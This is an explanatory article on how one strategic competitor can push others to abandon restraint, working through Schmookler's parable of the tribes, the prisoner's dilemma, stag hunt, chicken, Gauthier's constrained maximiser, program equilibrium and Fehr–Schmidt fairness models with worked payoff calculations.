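# The game theory dilemma: when one strategic competitor forces others to follow

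## The argument and the games used to state it

The game theory dilemma is an argument about competitors who have no authority over them to enforce rules. If one of them pursues only its own advantage while the others hold back, the others lose. So they copy it, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back. Writers have applied this argument to tribes, armed states, businesses and, in recent years, the companies and countries that build artificial intelligence.

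Andrew Schmookler, an American author, told the argument as a story in 1984. Several tribes live within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all may live in peace, but one tribe wants to expand and conquer. It attacks a neighbour, kills the people and takes their land. It then defeats a second tribe, subjugates the people and remakes their society to serve its own. A third tribe flees to a poor and inaccessible place, and the growing empire takes its old territory. The remaining tribes decide to fight. To resist an enemy with better weapons or tighter organisation, they have to adopt these themselves, so they come to resemble the society they are resisting.

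Schmookler names the four outcomes destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation. Critics point out that the list omits others, such as alliance. All four outcomes spread what he calls the ways of power. He concludes that no tribe can choose peace by itself, but "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power."

Only one of the four outcomes, imitation, involves a decision to copy the aggressor. The tribes that die, submit or flee never adopt the aggressor's ways by choice. Their own ways disappear, either entirely or from the good land, and the aggressor's replace them. This is selection, and it would work even if nobody reasoned about anything. It is also slow. Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes*, the book that contains the story, allows that weak societies can survive beside strong ones for centuries before the strong ones turn on them. He is mainly interested in this slow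 selection, which he offers as an explanation of why civilisation has served human needs so badly. He calls it an extremely important force in history, though he doesn't call it the only one. The argument that a strategic rival *forces* others to follow relies on imitation, where a threatened society considers its options and picks the one it would rather have avoided.

Without the tribes, the argument runs like this:

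1. The actors affect one another, and nobody can enforce agreements between them.
2. At least one actor is strategic, or the others fear that it is.
3. Against such a rival, restraint does worse than following.
4. The loss from restraint is too great to bear.
5. No answer except imitation gives protection.

Therefore all follow, and all are worse off than they would have been under mutual restraint.

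Here, a strategic actor does whatever best serves its own ends, given what it expects others to do, and has no commitment to restraint. A restrained actor passes up an advantage because of a norm, a promise or concern for others. An actor follows when it drops restraint because a rival has, or because it expects the rival to.

The first premise describes what political scientists call anarchy, meaning the absence of a common authority rather than disorder. Thomas Hobbes made it famous as the "state of nature". Oye (1985) explains in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee their promises because no higher power can hold them to their word, and that the possibility of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave everyone better off. Oye adds that states often cooperate anyway, so anarchy makes the problem possible but does not determine the outcome.

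The third premise is about falling behind rivals, and the fourth is about being eliminated. A shop that closes on Sundays may earn less than its rivals for decades and still stay in business, so the third premise is true of it and the fourth is false. A tribe that loses a war of extermination does not survive. The fifth premise rules out escape. The third tribe in the story could flee, but it lost its land by doing so.

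The last part of the conclusion, that all are worse off, follows only if each actor prefers a world where everyone holds back to one where nobody does, which the five premises do not state. In the parable, the peaceful tribes clearly have this preference. It is less clear that the aggressor does, since it gains a great deal from its first three neighbours and would prefer mutual restraint only if the others armed well enough to stop it.

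### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it as a systematic theory in 1944. A "game" is any situation where at least one party has to anticipate the others to do well, and the parties are called players.

A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. In the simplest games, only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of a person ranking three bundles of goods, where scores of 3, 2 and 1 convey the same information as scores of 7,326, 12.6 and minus 1,000,000. Payoffs do not have to represent money or selfish goals. They cover whatever the player is trying to bring about, so economists and biologists can use the same methods for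 a person, a bee, a firm or a country.

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the most, given what the others do. A choice is dominant if it is the best response to anything the others might do, so a player who has one doesn't need to guess what the others are planning. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player is making a best response to the rest, so nobody can gain by changing their choice alone. An equilibrium can therefore persist even when it is bad for everyone and every player would prefer that they all change together.

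The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation tested a game with this structure in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to understand. In the version in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook supplement, two accomplices sit in separate cells. Each serves one year if both keep quiet, or five if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and the other serves ten years.

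Keeping quiet is "cooperating" with the accomplice and talking is "defecting". The same words carry over to the tribes, where restraint counts as cooperation and dropping it counts as defection. With higher numbers for better outcomes, the game looks like this, the row player's payoff coming first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
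| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names. A lone defector gets the temptation, 5. Two cooperators each get the reward, 3. Two defectors each get the punishment, 1. A lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, 0.

### Four games, four kinds of rivalry

Changing the order of those four payoffs produces different games, and how a restrained player should respond to a defector depends on the game. The numbers below are illustrative, and each player faces the same set.

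| Game | Temptation | Reward | Punishment | Sucker's payoff | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Deadlock | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Defect | Defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the restrained player should follow. But a player facing a cooperator should defect too, because defecting gets 5 rather than 3. Defection is therefore dominant, and both players defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the reasoning requires each player to know only their own payoffs, so neither has to believe anything about the other's character.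 The game fits the parable a little awkwardly, because in a single round restraint was already a poor choice before the aggressor arrived.

The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can bring down a stag and eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes, the deserter eats lightly and the loyal hunter gets nothing. Each player does best to match the other's choice, since cooperating with a cooperator yields 4 instead of 3 and defecting against a defector yields 2 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where everyone hunts the stag and one where everyone chases rabbits. Both hunters prefer the first, but doubt about each other keeps them from it. Because one player's defection changes what the other should do, the stag hunt fits the idea that "one forces others to follow" better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

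If the sizes of the payoffs matter and not just their order, we can calculate how likely cooperation must be for a hunter to do better by cooperating too. Let *p* be the probability that the other hunter cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A hunter who thinks the partner is as likely to stay as to leave should therefore go after the rabbit, even though neither of them wants to cheat.

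In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other becomes a hero. If neither swerves, they crash. A player who expects the other to swerve should drive on, for a payoff of 5 instead of 3. A player who is sure the other will *not* swerve should swerve, for 1 instead of 0. The argument for following fails in this game because the aggressor gets what it wants when the restrained player gives way, and copying the aggressor would leave the restrained player worse off. The driver who swerves may well resent the result, but if they resent it enough to prefer a crash, the payoffs are wrong and the game is no longer chicken.

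Neither driver has a dominant choice, and in each of the two equilibria one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each driver therefore benefits from looking reckless. As W. W. Norton describes it, the winner is whoever convinces the other, by bluster or reputation, of a greater willingness to risk the crash, and analysts have usually treated nuclear crises as games of this kind. With the numbers in the table, a driver should keep going whenever the chance that the other will swerve is better than one in three, so two drivers who both believe the chance is that high will collide.

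Deadlock gets less attention because its outcome is not puzzling. Both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation (3 to 2 with these numbers), so both defect and neither wishes they had both cooperated. Oye gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union if both had really preferred an arms race to arms control. A player facing a defector should defect in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, and an observer who sees only the behaviour could not tell the two games apart. They differ in that an enforceable agreement to cooperate would help both sides in the prisoner's dilemma but not in deadlock.

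Oye passes on advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner. Medical students learn to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats, and students of politics who see conflict should likewise consider deadlock before asking why two governments missed a chance to cooperate. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner goes further and argues that neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma usually fits the conflicts between states that people use it to explain.

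The premises of the argument correspond to comparisons between payoffs. Premise three, that restraint does worse than following, means that the punishment is greater than the sucker's payoff, which is not true in chicken. The claim that everyone ends up worse off means that the reward is greater than the punishment, which is not true in deadlock. Both conditions hold in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Of these two, only the prisoner's dilemma has a temptation greater than the reward, which gives even a player who trusts the others a reason to start.

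### From two players to many

The parable has many tribes, but the games above have only two players. The usual way to extend the prisoner's dilemma to more players is the public goods game. Suppose ten villagers have 10 coins each, which they can keep or put into a common pot. Someone triples whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who gave nothing. A villager gets back only three-tenths of a coin for each coin put in, so keeping the money is the dominant strategy. If everyone does that, they each end up with 10 coins, when they could have had 30 by all putting their coins in.

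If one villager defects while nine contribute, the pot holds 90 coins, which triple to 270. Each villager receives 27, and the defector, who also kept 10, has 37. The contributors have reason to be annoyed, but 27 is still far more than the 10 they would each have if everyone kept their money. Contributors end up with less than 10 only if at least seven villagers stop giving. The defector is a free rider but does not threaten to ruin anyone. Each contributor still has a selfish reason to stop contributing, but that reason existed before the defection and has not changed because of it.

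The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to a worse problem than free riding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two separately. Pettit's "foul-dealer" takes advantage of other people's cooperation in a way that leaves them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The main example is disarmament without a government. Universal disarmament is better for everyone than universal armament, but if all disarm except one, the holdout can subjugate the rest, who would have been safer had they all kept their weapons. This is almost exactly the case of Schmookler's tribe. The two-player prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, since a lone cooperator gets 0, less than the 1 each player gets when both defect. With more than two players, a lone defector may be a foul-dealer or only a free rider.

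### Other names for the argument

The phrase "game theory dilemma" is not a technical term and has no agreed origin. It is the subtitle of *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with the political scientist Sonja Amadae. The episode notes define it as the idea that "if I adopt game theory logic and you don't, you lose," which covers the third premise. The Center's companion essay, *The World That Game Theory Built*, also includes the next step, that once some actors play this way, everyone else feels pressure to follow. The episode notes also describe game theory as the doctrine that cooperation is irrational. That description is fair for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma but wrong for the stag hunt.

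The idea is much older than the label. Schmookler found partial versions of it in the Victorian essayist Walter Bagehot, the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, the historian William McNeill and the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, among others, though he thought none of them had developed it beyond its beginnings. A closely related idea in international relations is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Another, from debates about taxes and regulation, is the race to the bottom, in which governments undercut one another to attract business until all of them have given up something they wanted to keep.

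In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) uses Moloch, a demon from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to personify what he also calls multipolar traps. In such a trap, people competing over one thing get a chance to pull ahead by sacrificing some other value. Those who take the chance prosper and those who refuse it die out, until everyone has about the same relative position as before and the sacrificed value is gone.

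Alexander's examples include arms races, sweatshops and an island of rats that stop making art because the rats that don't make it leave more offspring. He also imagines a country where everyone must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses the shocks or refuses to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it lasts because each expects the others to enforce it. Unlike a firm that cuts wages, a citizen who takes the shocks gains no advantage over the others. If all the citizens stopped at once, none would have a reason to start again, so their situation is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

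## What it means to reason as a rational competitor

People who make this argument often describe the strategic rival as "rational", which can mean four things. The rival may pursue its goals consistently, whatever they are. It may care only about itself. It may want a relative gain, which means being ahead of others rather than better off than before. Or it may refuse to bind itself, breaking any promise once keeping it no longer serves its goals. Game theorists assume only consistency. Anyone who relies on the other three has to show that they are true of the particular actor.

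Consistency is a modest requirement. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea fails it, because no set of numbers can represent those preferences. When outcomes are uncertain, a consistent player picks the option with the highest average payoff, as the stag hunter did when deciding whether to trust a partner. A charity trying to vaccinate as many children as possible can be just as consistent as a ruthless firm.

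Self-interest is broader than selfishness. The philosopher Derek Parfit points out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that much of a person's happiness comes from the happiness of those they love. Someone can therefore be purely self-interested and still spend most of their time helping their family.

### The same money, different games

Suppose two people play for coins, using the amounts from the prisoner's dilemma above. The amounts are the same in every row of this table, but the players value them differently.

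| What each player wants | Temptation | Reward | Punishment | Sucker's payoff | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own coins | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Their own coins, plus half the value of the other's | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| The largest total for both | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | No dilemma, since cooperating is always best |
| The largest lead over the other | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | Pure contest, since defecting is always best |

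Two altruists who want the largest total will both cooperate, because cooperating raises the total whatever the other does. Players who care half as much about the other's coins as about their own are playing chicken. If one of them meets a ruthless opponent, the best response is to cooperate and let the opponent take the 5 coins. That player gets no coins but prefers this to both defecting. With these amounts, any player who gives the other's coins more than a quarter of the weight of their own would rather cooperate with a defector than defect too.

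If two players care only about being ahead of each other, they lose nothing they value when both defect, because mutual defection leaves them level, just as mutual cooperation does. The claim that mutual defection leaves everyone worse off is therefore false for them. The same motive makes the game of chicken more dangerous. A driver who swerves alone falls behind, while a crash leaves both drivers level, so a driver who cares only about the lead never swerves.

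Unselfish people can still face a prisoner's dilemma if they care about different people. Parfit imagines two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm, or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child is better off if that parent saves it. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm. For the same reason, replacing selfish leaders with leaders devoted to their own nations would not solve the problem.

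Theorists disagree about how much of a person's outlook payoffs should include. The economist Ken Binmore argues that if players care about each other, the analyst can add that concern to their payoffs. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, replies that it is hard to work out how much to add. If payoffs include everything that could affect the choice, a player's cooperation only shows that the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Robert Sugden avoids this result in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* by treating payoffs as a record of what people would choose if no other decision-maker were involved. This leaves open whether they should cooperate with another person, and one can say they should without contradiction.

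### Parfit on self-interest that defeats itself

Parfit examines the theory that each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for ourselves. In one of his examples, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for taking him home. But the stranded man cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he was home, paying would be a pure loss, so he would not pay. Both of them know this, so the stranger refuses and the man spends the night in the desert.

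The stranded traveler would have been better off if he were trustworthy, even though he would then have had to pay for his rescue. But he cannot commit himself to paying. Parfit denies that this refutes the self-interest theory, because someone who believes the theory should become trustworthy if he can. The theory would fail by its own standard only if it recommended the untrustworthiness that left him stranded.

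If everybody in a prisoner's dilemma succeeds in doing what is best for themselves, their acts leave each of them worse off than if nobody had. Parfit calls a theory with this result "directly collectively self-defeating". People who cooperate can point out to people who defect that the cooperators are better off, even in self-interested terms.

Parfit replies on behalf of the defectors that each cooperator is better off because of what the *others* did, and has still passed up a benefit they could have had. The self-interest theory is about what one person has reason to do, and each person who follows it gets the better outcome of the two open to them. It would fail by its own standard only as an answer to how we should all act. If self-interested people had to choose a code for schools to teach, they would choose some version of morality.

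A bad result for the group does not prove that a player who followed a defector reasoned badly. Parfit remarks that many bad theories do not fail on their own terms, and later in the book he rejects the self-interest theory on other grounds.

He also doubts that many real conflicts between two parties are true prisoner's dilemmas. In a true one, neither side's choice can affect what the other does, now or later. He thinks this might hold for secret weapons research but probably not for deploying weapons, which the other side can see and respond to. Dilemmas among very large numbers of people are much more common, because one person's choice will hardly influence the rest.

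### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that rational people could cooperate even when defecting would benefit them more. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he describes a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people disposed to do the same and defects against everyone else. A *straightforward maximiser* takes the best available payoff every time. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because of its benefits in dealings with similar people, and it is rational to act on that disposition once someone has it.

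If everyone could judge everyone else's disposition perfectly, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. Gauthier makes the weaker assumption that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong. Whether a person benefits from being a constrained maximiser then depends on how often these mistakes happen.

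Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a fellow cooperator and gets exploited. To keep things simple, suppose that two constrained maximisers who fail to recognise each other both defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are:

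- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4*rq*

Both start from the 1 that mutual defection brings. The constrained maximiser gains 2 more whenever cooperation succeeds and loses 1 whenever a cheat succeeds. The straightforward maximiser gains 4 from each successful cheat. Constraint therefore pays when

*p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*) / 2*r*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when recognition is more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, it has to be more than 6.5 times as likely. For example, if the probability of recognition, *p*, is 0.8 and the probability of exploitation, *q*, is 0.2, constrained maximisers in the evenly divided population average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, constrained maximisers average 1.6 and straightforward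 maximisers 1.8.

With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a newcomer does better as a constrained maximiser than as a straightforward one only if more than a fifth of the population is already constrained. Gauthier set out to solve the prisoner's dilemma, but the choice of what kind of person to be now looks like a stag hunt, in which it is best to be trustworthy only if enough others are. Franssen (1994) makes a related criticism in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, contending that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, whereas a strategic choice must allow for others who are also choosing.

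A more familiar objection is that pretending to be a constrained maximiser would do better than being one. Suppose someone convincingly appears to be a constrained maximiser and then defects. In the evenly divided population, genuine constrained maximisers would cooperate with this impostor 80 per cent of the time, and the impostor would average 2.6, well above their 1.7. Gauthier's argument needs such impostors to be rare, and translucency is supposed to ensure that they are. Translucency may be a more realistic assumption for large organisations than for individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, firms and countries may be more transparent than people because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

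Even if nobody could pretend, Parfit would not accept Gauthier's second step. He describes a householder threatened by an armed robber. The householder might do well to take a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, since threats would then be useless against him. Taking the drug would be rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Similarly, the stranded driver might have good reason to make himself trustworthy, but paying the reward could still be irrational by the standard of self-interest.

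Sugden instead reads Gauthier's idea as a form of "team reasoning", in which people ask what *we* should do. He gives the example of two footballers who must both go left or both go right, with no time to speak. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance if they split. Both want a goal, but a player who asks only "what should I do, given what I expect my teammate to do?" has no reason to go right until he has a reason to expect his teammate to go right, and the teammate is in the same position. If they ask what the two of them should do, the answer is clearly to go right. Team reasoning would also recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but there each player would do better by defecting while the other cooperates.

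### Cooperation in a single play

Even selfish players have a reason to cooperate when they meet repeatedly, because defecting may hurt them later. Cooperation between players who will meet only once is harder to explain. Two proposals would allow it, and both depend on a special connection between the players.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for the idea that perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision. Two such players would either both cooperate or both defect, and since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, both should cooperate. Amadae imagines five prisoners who each approach the dilemma differently, including a "Platonic Reasoner" who thinks this way.

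Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players are not perfect copies. Let *c* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as I do, whichever choice I make. Cooperating is then worth 3*c* on average, and defecting is worth *c* + 5(1 − *c*), or 5 − 4*c*. Cooperating is worth more when *c* is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

Most game theorists reject this reasoning, and Binmore calls it magical thinking. They object that my choice does not *cause* the other player's, so I get more by defecting whatever the other player has decided. The philosopher David Lewis linked this disagreement to Newcomb's problem, in which I can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that I would leave the second box untouched. Some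 people would take only the closed box because they treat their choice as evidence of what it contains, while others would take both because their choice can't change what is already there. Philosophers still defend both positions, so superrationality rests on a disputed theory of choice as well as on the assumption that the players think alike. It offers no protection against a rival known to think differently, so a player facing such a rival should defect.

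Computer programs can link two players' choices in a way that even a sceptic about superrationality would accept. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers deciding whether to let others use their disk space. Each submits a program to make the decision, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 3. A programmer who submitted a different program would face defection and get at most 1. Neither can gain by being the only one to switch, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

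These programmers can be as selfish as anyone in a prisoner's dilemma, and no one has to trust anyone's character. But the programs must be able to read one another's code, and the code they read must be the code that actually runs. In effect, the players can make a binding conditional promise and prove that it is binding.

Cooperation is only one possible result. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any attainable combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Two programs could therefore settle on mutual defection, or one player could always cooperate while the other does so half the time, for averages of 1.5 and 4 respectively. The exact-copy rule is also fragile, since two programs that both use it will defect if they differ by a single character. *Robust program equilibrium*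 (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile program that simulates its opponent and copies its action. With a small probability, the program cooperates without running the simulation, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

### The charge that strategic thinking spreads

Some critics see a problem in strategic reasoning even before any payoffs are specified. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who ran early experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategic analysis trains people to be detached and unscrupulous. He thought it was rational for each player to cooperate so that both could get the better result. As Amadae recounts in *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*, the economist Thomas Schelling found this naive. In a review, he complained that Rapoport wanted to "redefine rationality" to make cooperation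 collectively rational even when individual incentives worked against it. Both men thought it foolish to assume that others will act from conscience.

Amadae thinks Schelling never answered Rapoport's main point. Warning a diplomat not to count on the other side's kindness is different from teaching the diplomat that being uncooperative is rational. Amadae also thinks that people who expect selfishness and build institutions around it may bring it about.

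*Prisoners of Reason* describes four ways a prisoner might reason in the prisoner's dilemma. A commando stays silent out of honour, and a team member stays silent because that is best for the pair. An "assurance seeker" would stay silent if sure the partner would too, but confesses for fear that the partner will confess. *Homo strategicus* confesses because confessing gives a better outcome whatever the partner does. Amadae says most game theorists endorse only this last way of reasoning. An observer who sees the assurance seeker confess may mistake them for *Homo strategicus*. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to guarantee the partner's silence and see who still confesses.

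The usual defence is that game theory describes incentives without recommending motives. It identifies the best responses for any given preferences, including generous ones. Amadae replies that in practice analysts fill in the payoff table with things they can measure, such as money or years in prison, and leave out promises and fair play. The defence seems right about the mathematics. If a player feels more than 2 units of guilt for breaking a promise to a faithful partner, the temptation payoff falls from 5 to below the reward of 3, and a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But that adjustment helps only if the analyst knows about the guilt and includes it.

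The critics' worry about expectations also matters more in some games than in others. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a lesson in distrust changes nothing, because defection was already dominant. In the earlier stag hunt, each hunter needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will cooperate. If a course on strategy lowers their confidence from 80 to 60 per cent, both will go after rabbits, and each will take the other's desertion as proof of what the course taught. Researchers have run experiments on economics students to test whether such courses really have this effect.

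## When one strategic player changes what others should do

The third premise of the argument is that restraint does worse than following when a rival is strategic. People who say that the rival *forces* the others to follow are claiming something more. They mean that restraint was the best response until the rival abandoned it, and that it no longer is. To check this, compare what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator with what the same player gains by defecting against a defector. With the payoffs used earlier for the four games, the gains are:

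| Game | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector | Effect of the rival's defection on the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +2 | +1 | None, since defecting is best either way |
| Stag hunt | −1 | +2 | Changes it from cooperating to defecting |
| Chicken | +2 | −1 | Changes it from defecting to cooperating |
| Deadlock | +3 | +3 | None, since defecting is best either way |

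In the prisoner's dilemma, a restrained player would gain by defecting whatever the rival does, so the rival's defection adds no new reason to defect. With these payoffs, it even reduces the gain from defecting, from 2 to 1.

So if someone truthfully says "I would have cooperated, but they left me no choice", they were not in a prisoner's dilemma, at least once the payoffs include everything they care about. Someone who would rather get 3 by cooperating with a cooperator than 5 by defecting, but who defects against a defector, has the preferences of a stag hunter. Researchers call such people conditional cooperators, because they cooperate as long as enough others do. A rival who defects changes what a conditional cooperator should do from cooperating to defecting, whereas in chicken a rival's defection makes cooperating the better choice.

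### Complements and substitutes

Many choices are about how much to do, and economists have more general terms for how one person's choice affects another's. An action is a *strategic complement* if one actor doing more of it gives others a reason to do more, and a *strategic substitute* if it gives them a reason to do less. Diners in a noisy restaurant, for example, have to raise their voices because everyone else has. Shortcuts are substitutes, since the next driver does better on the main road when many others take the shortcut. Firms' output is often a strategic substitute too, because a rival's extra output lowers the price.

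Defection is a complement in the stag hunt and a substitute in both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma above. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from defecting falls from 2 to 1 when the other player also defects, which is too small a change to alter anyone's choice. A rival can force others to follow only if defection is a complement and the effect is strong enough to turn their loss from defecting into a gain.

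The distinction also affects how much influence a minority has. Suppose ten people each choose a level of some activity, and all of them normally choose 10. Two of them go up to 20 regardless of what the others do. If the other eight stayed at 10, the group's average would be 12. If the activity is a complement and each of the eight adds half a unit for every unit by which the average exceeds 10, they settle at about 11.7, which amplifies the pair's effect and raises the average to 13.3. If the activity is a substitute and each of the eight cuts back by half a unit instead, they settle at about 9.3, which partly cancels the pair's effect and brings the average to 11.4.

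Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied this effect in groups whose members differ in how well they predict one another. Sophisticated people foresee what naive people will do and adjust to it, while naive people don't adjust to others. Naive people therefore have a disproportionate effect when choices are complements, and sophisticated people do when choices are substitutes.

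The effect can be large. *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others* (Bomfim, 1996) models an economy where each producer's output rises with total output. Some producers forecast by a rule of thumb, and the rest correctly predict what everyone will do, including the users of the rule. When this dependence was strong enough, even a small minority of rule-of-thumb forecasters prolonged swings in output by more than their share of the population would suggest. The accurate forecasters anticipated the others' mistakes, but it was in their interest to go along with them.

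A strategic actor who defects whatever the others do has the same kind of influence as the stubborn pair, even if that actor is far from naive. So does someone who always holds back on principle. When choices are complements, a few people of either kind can pull the rest toward their own choice, but the dilemma describes only the pull toward defection.

Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a selfish minority can bring about a non-cooperative result for everyone if its behaviour gives the unselfish majority a reason to copy it. An unselfish minority can also bring about a cooperative result by giving the selfish majority a reason to cooperate. Predicting what a group will do therefore requires knowing whose behaviour changes the other side's incentives, as well as how many people of each type there are.

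In some settings, a selfish actor makes others more generous. *The Role of Altruism in Economic Interaction* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1993) examines whether altruists or egoists have the disproportionate effect, with blood donation as one of its cases. Donations can easily be substitutes. An altruist who gives because the hospital is short of blood has less reason to give when others have already done so, and more reason when they refuse. If an egoist refuses, the altruist may therefore give again instead of following the egoist's example, which lets the egoist take advantage of the altruist.

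### One selfish member in a group

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, worked out when a single selfish person can stop a whole group from cooperating. They assume that some people care only about their own money, while others also dislike inequality between themselves and the people they are playing with. In a group of *n* people, person *i* values an outcome at

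*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *α*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − *β*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0)

Here *xᵢ* is the person's own money, *xⱼ* is the money of another member, and each sum runs over all the other members. The second term, the displeasure of being behind, is *α* times the average amount by which the other members are ahead, counting zero for those who are not. The third term, the displeasure of being ahead, is *β* times the average amount by which the others are behind, counted the same way. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so *α* is at least as large as *β*, which lies between 0 and 1. For a selfish person, *α* and *β* are both zero.

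Suppose people with an *α* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.7 can give coins to a common pot. Each coin given returns half a coin to every member, including the giver. A selfish member never gives, because they would lose half of each coin. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so any gaps between members come from differences in what they gave.

In a group of four with one selfish member, suppose the other three all give the same amount. One of them considers giving one coin less:

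- The giver keeps a coin and loses the half coin it would have returned, for a gain of 0.5.
- The selfish member, one of the three others, is now ahead by one coin less. This is worth 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27.
- The two other givers are now one coin behind the person who cut back. This costs 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47.

The total is a gain of 0.30, so the giver cuts back. In a group of ten with one selfish member, the same calculation is 0.5 + 0.8 × 1/9 − 0.7 × 8/9, a loss of about 0.03, so all nine givers keep giving.

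The gain from cutting back grows with each member who gives nothing:

| Other members who give nothing | Gain from cutting back in a group of four | Gain from cutting back in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.30 | −0.03 |
| 2 | +0.80 | +0.13 |
| 3 | +1.30 | +0.30 |

With no selfish members, nobody in either group has a reason to stop giving. In the group of four, a selfish member's presence means the givers gain by cutting back, when they would otherwise lose. Once one giver stops, the two who remain have an even stronger reason to stop, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. Here one member fully forces the others to follow, because they would have kept giving without the selfish member.

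The collapse leaves everyone worse off. If each person starts with 10 coins and the three givers contribute everything, the givers end up with 15 each and the selfish member has 25. After the collapse, all four have 10. The givers valued the earlier outcome at about 12.3, even after subtracting their displeasure at the gap, so they are worse off by their own standards. The selfish member ends up with half of the 20 coins they would have had if everyone had given.

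The result in the group of ten is fragile. A second selfish member would end the giving, because a giver would then gain 0.13 by cutting back. Even with only one selfish member, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to give, because the first person to give a coin would lose half of it and fall behind all nine others. The nine givers are therefore in a stag hunt and will give only if they expect one another to.

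Larger groups do not always do better, either. Each coin here still returns half a coin to every member, so it produces five coins in total for a group of ten but only two for a group of four. The ten villagers described earlier got back three-tenths of a coin for each one they gave. With the same feelings, they would neither gain nor lose by cutting back when everyone else gave, and a single selfish villager would be enough to stop them all from giving.

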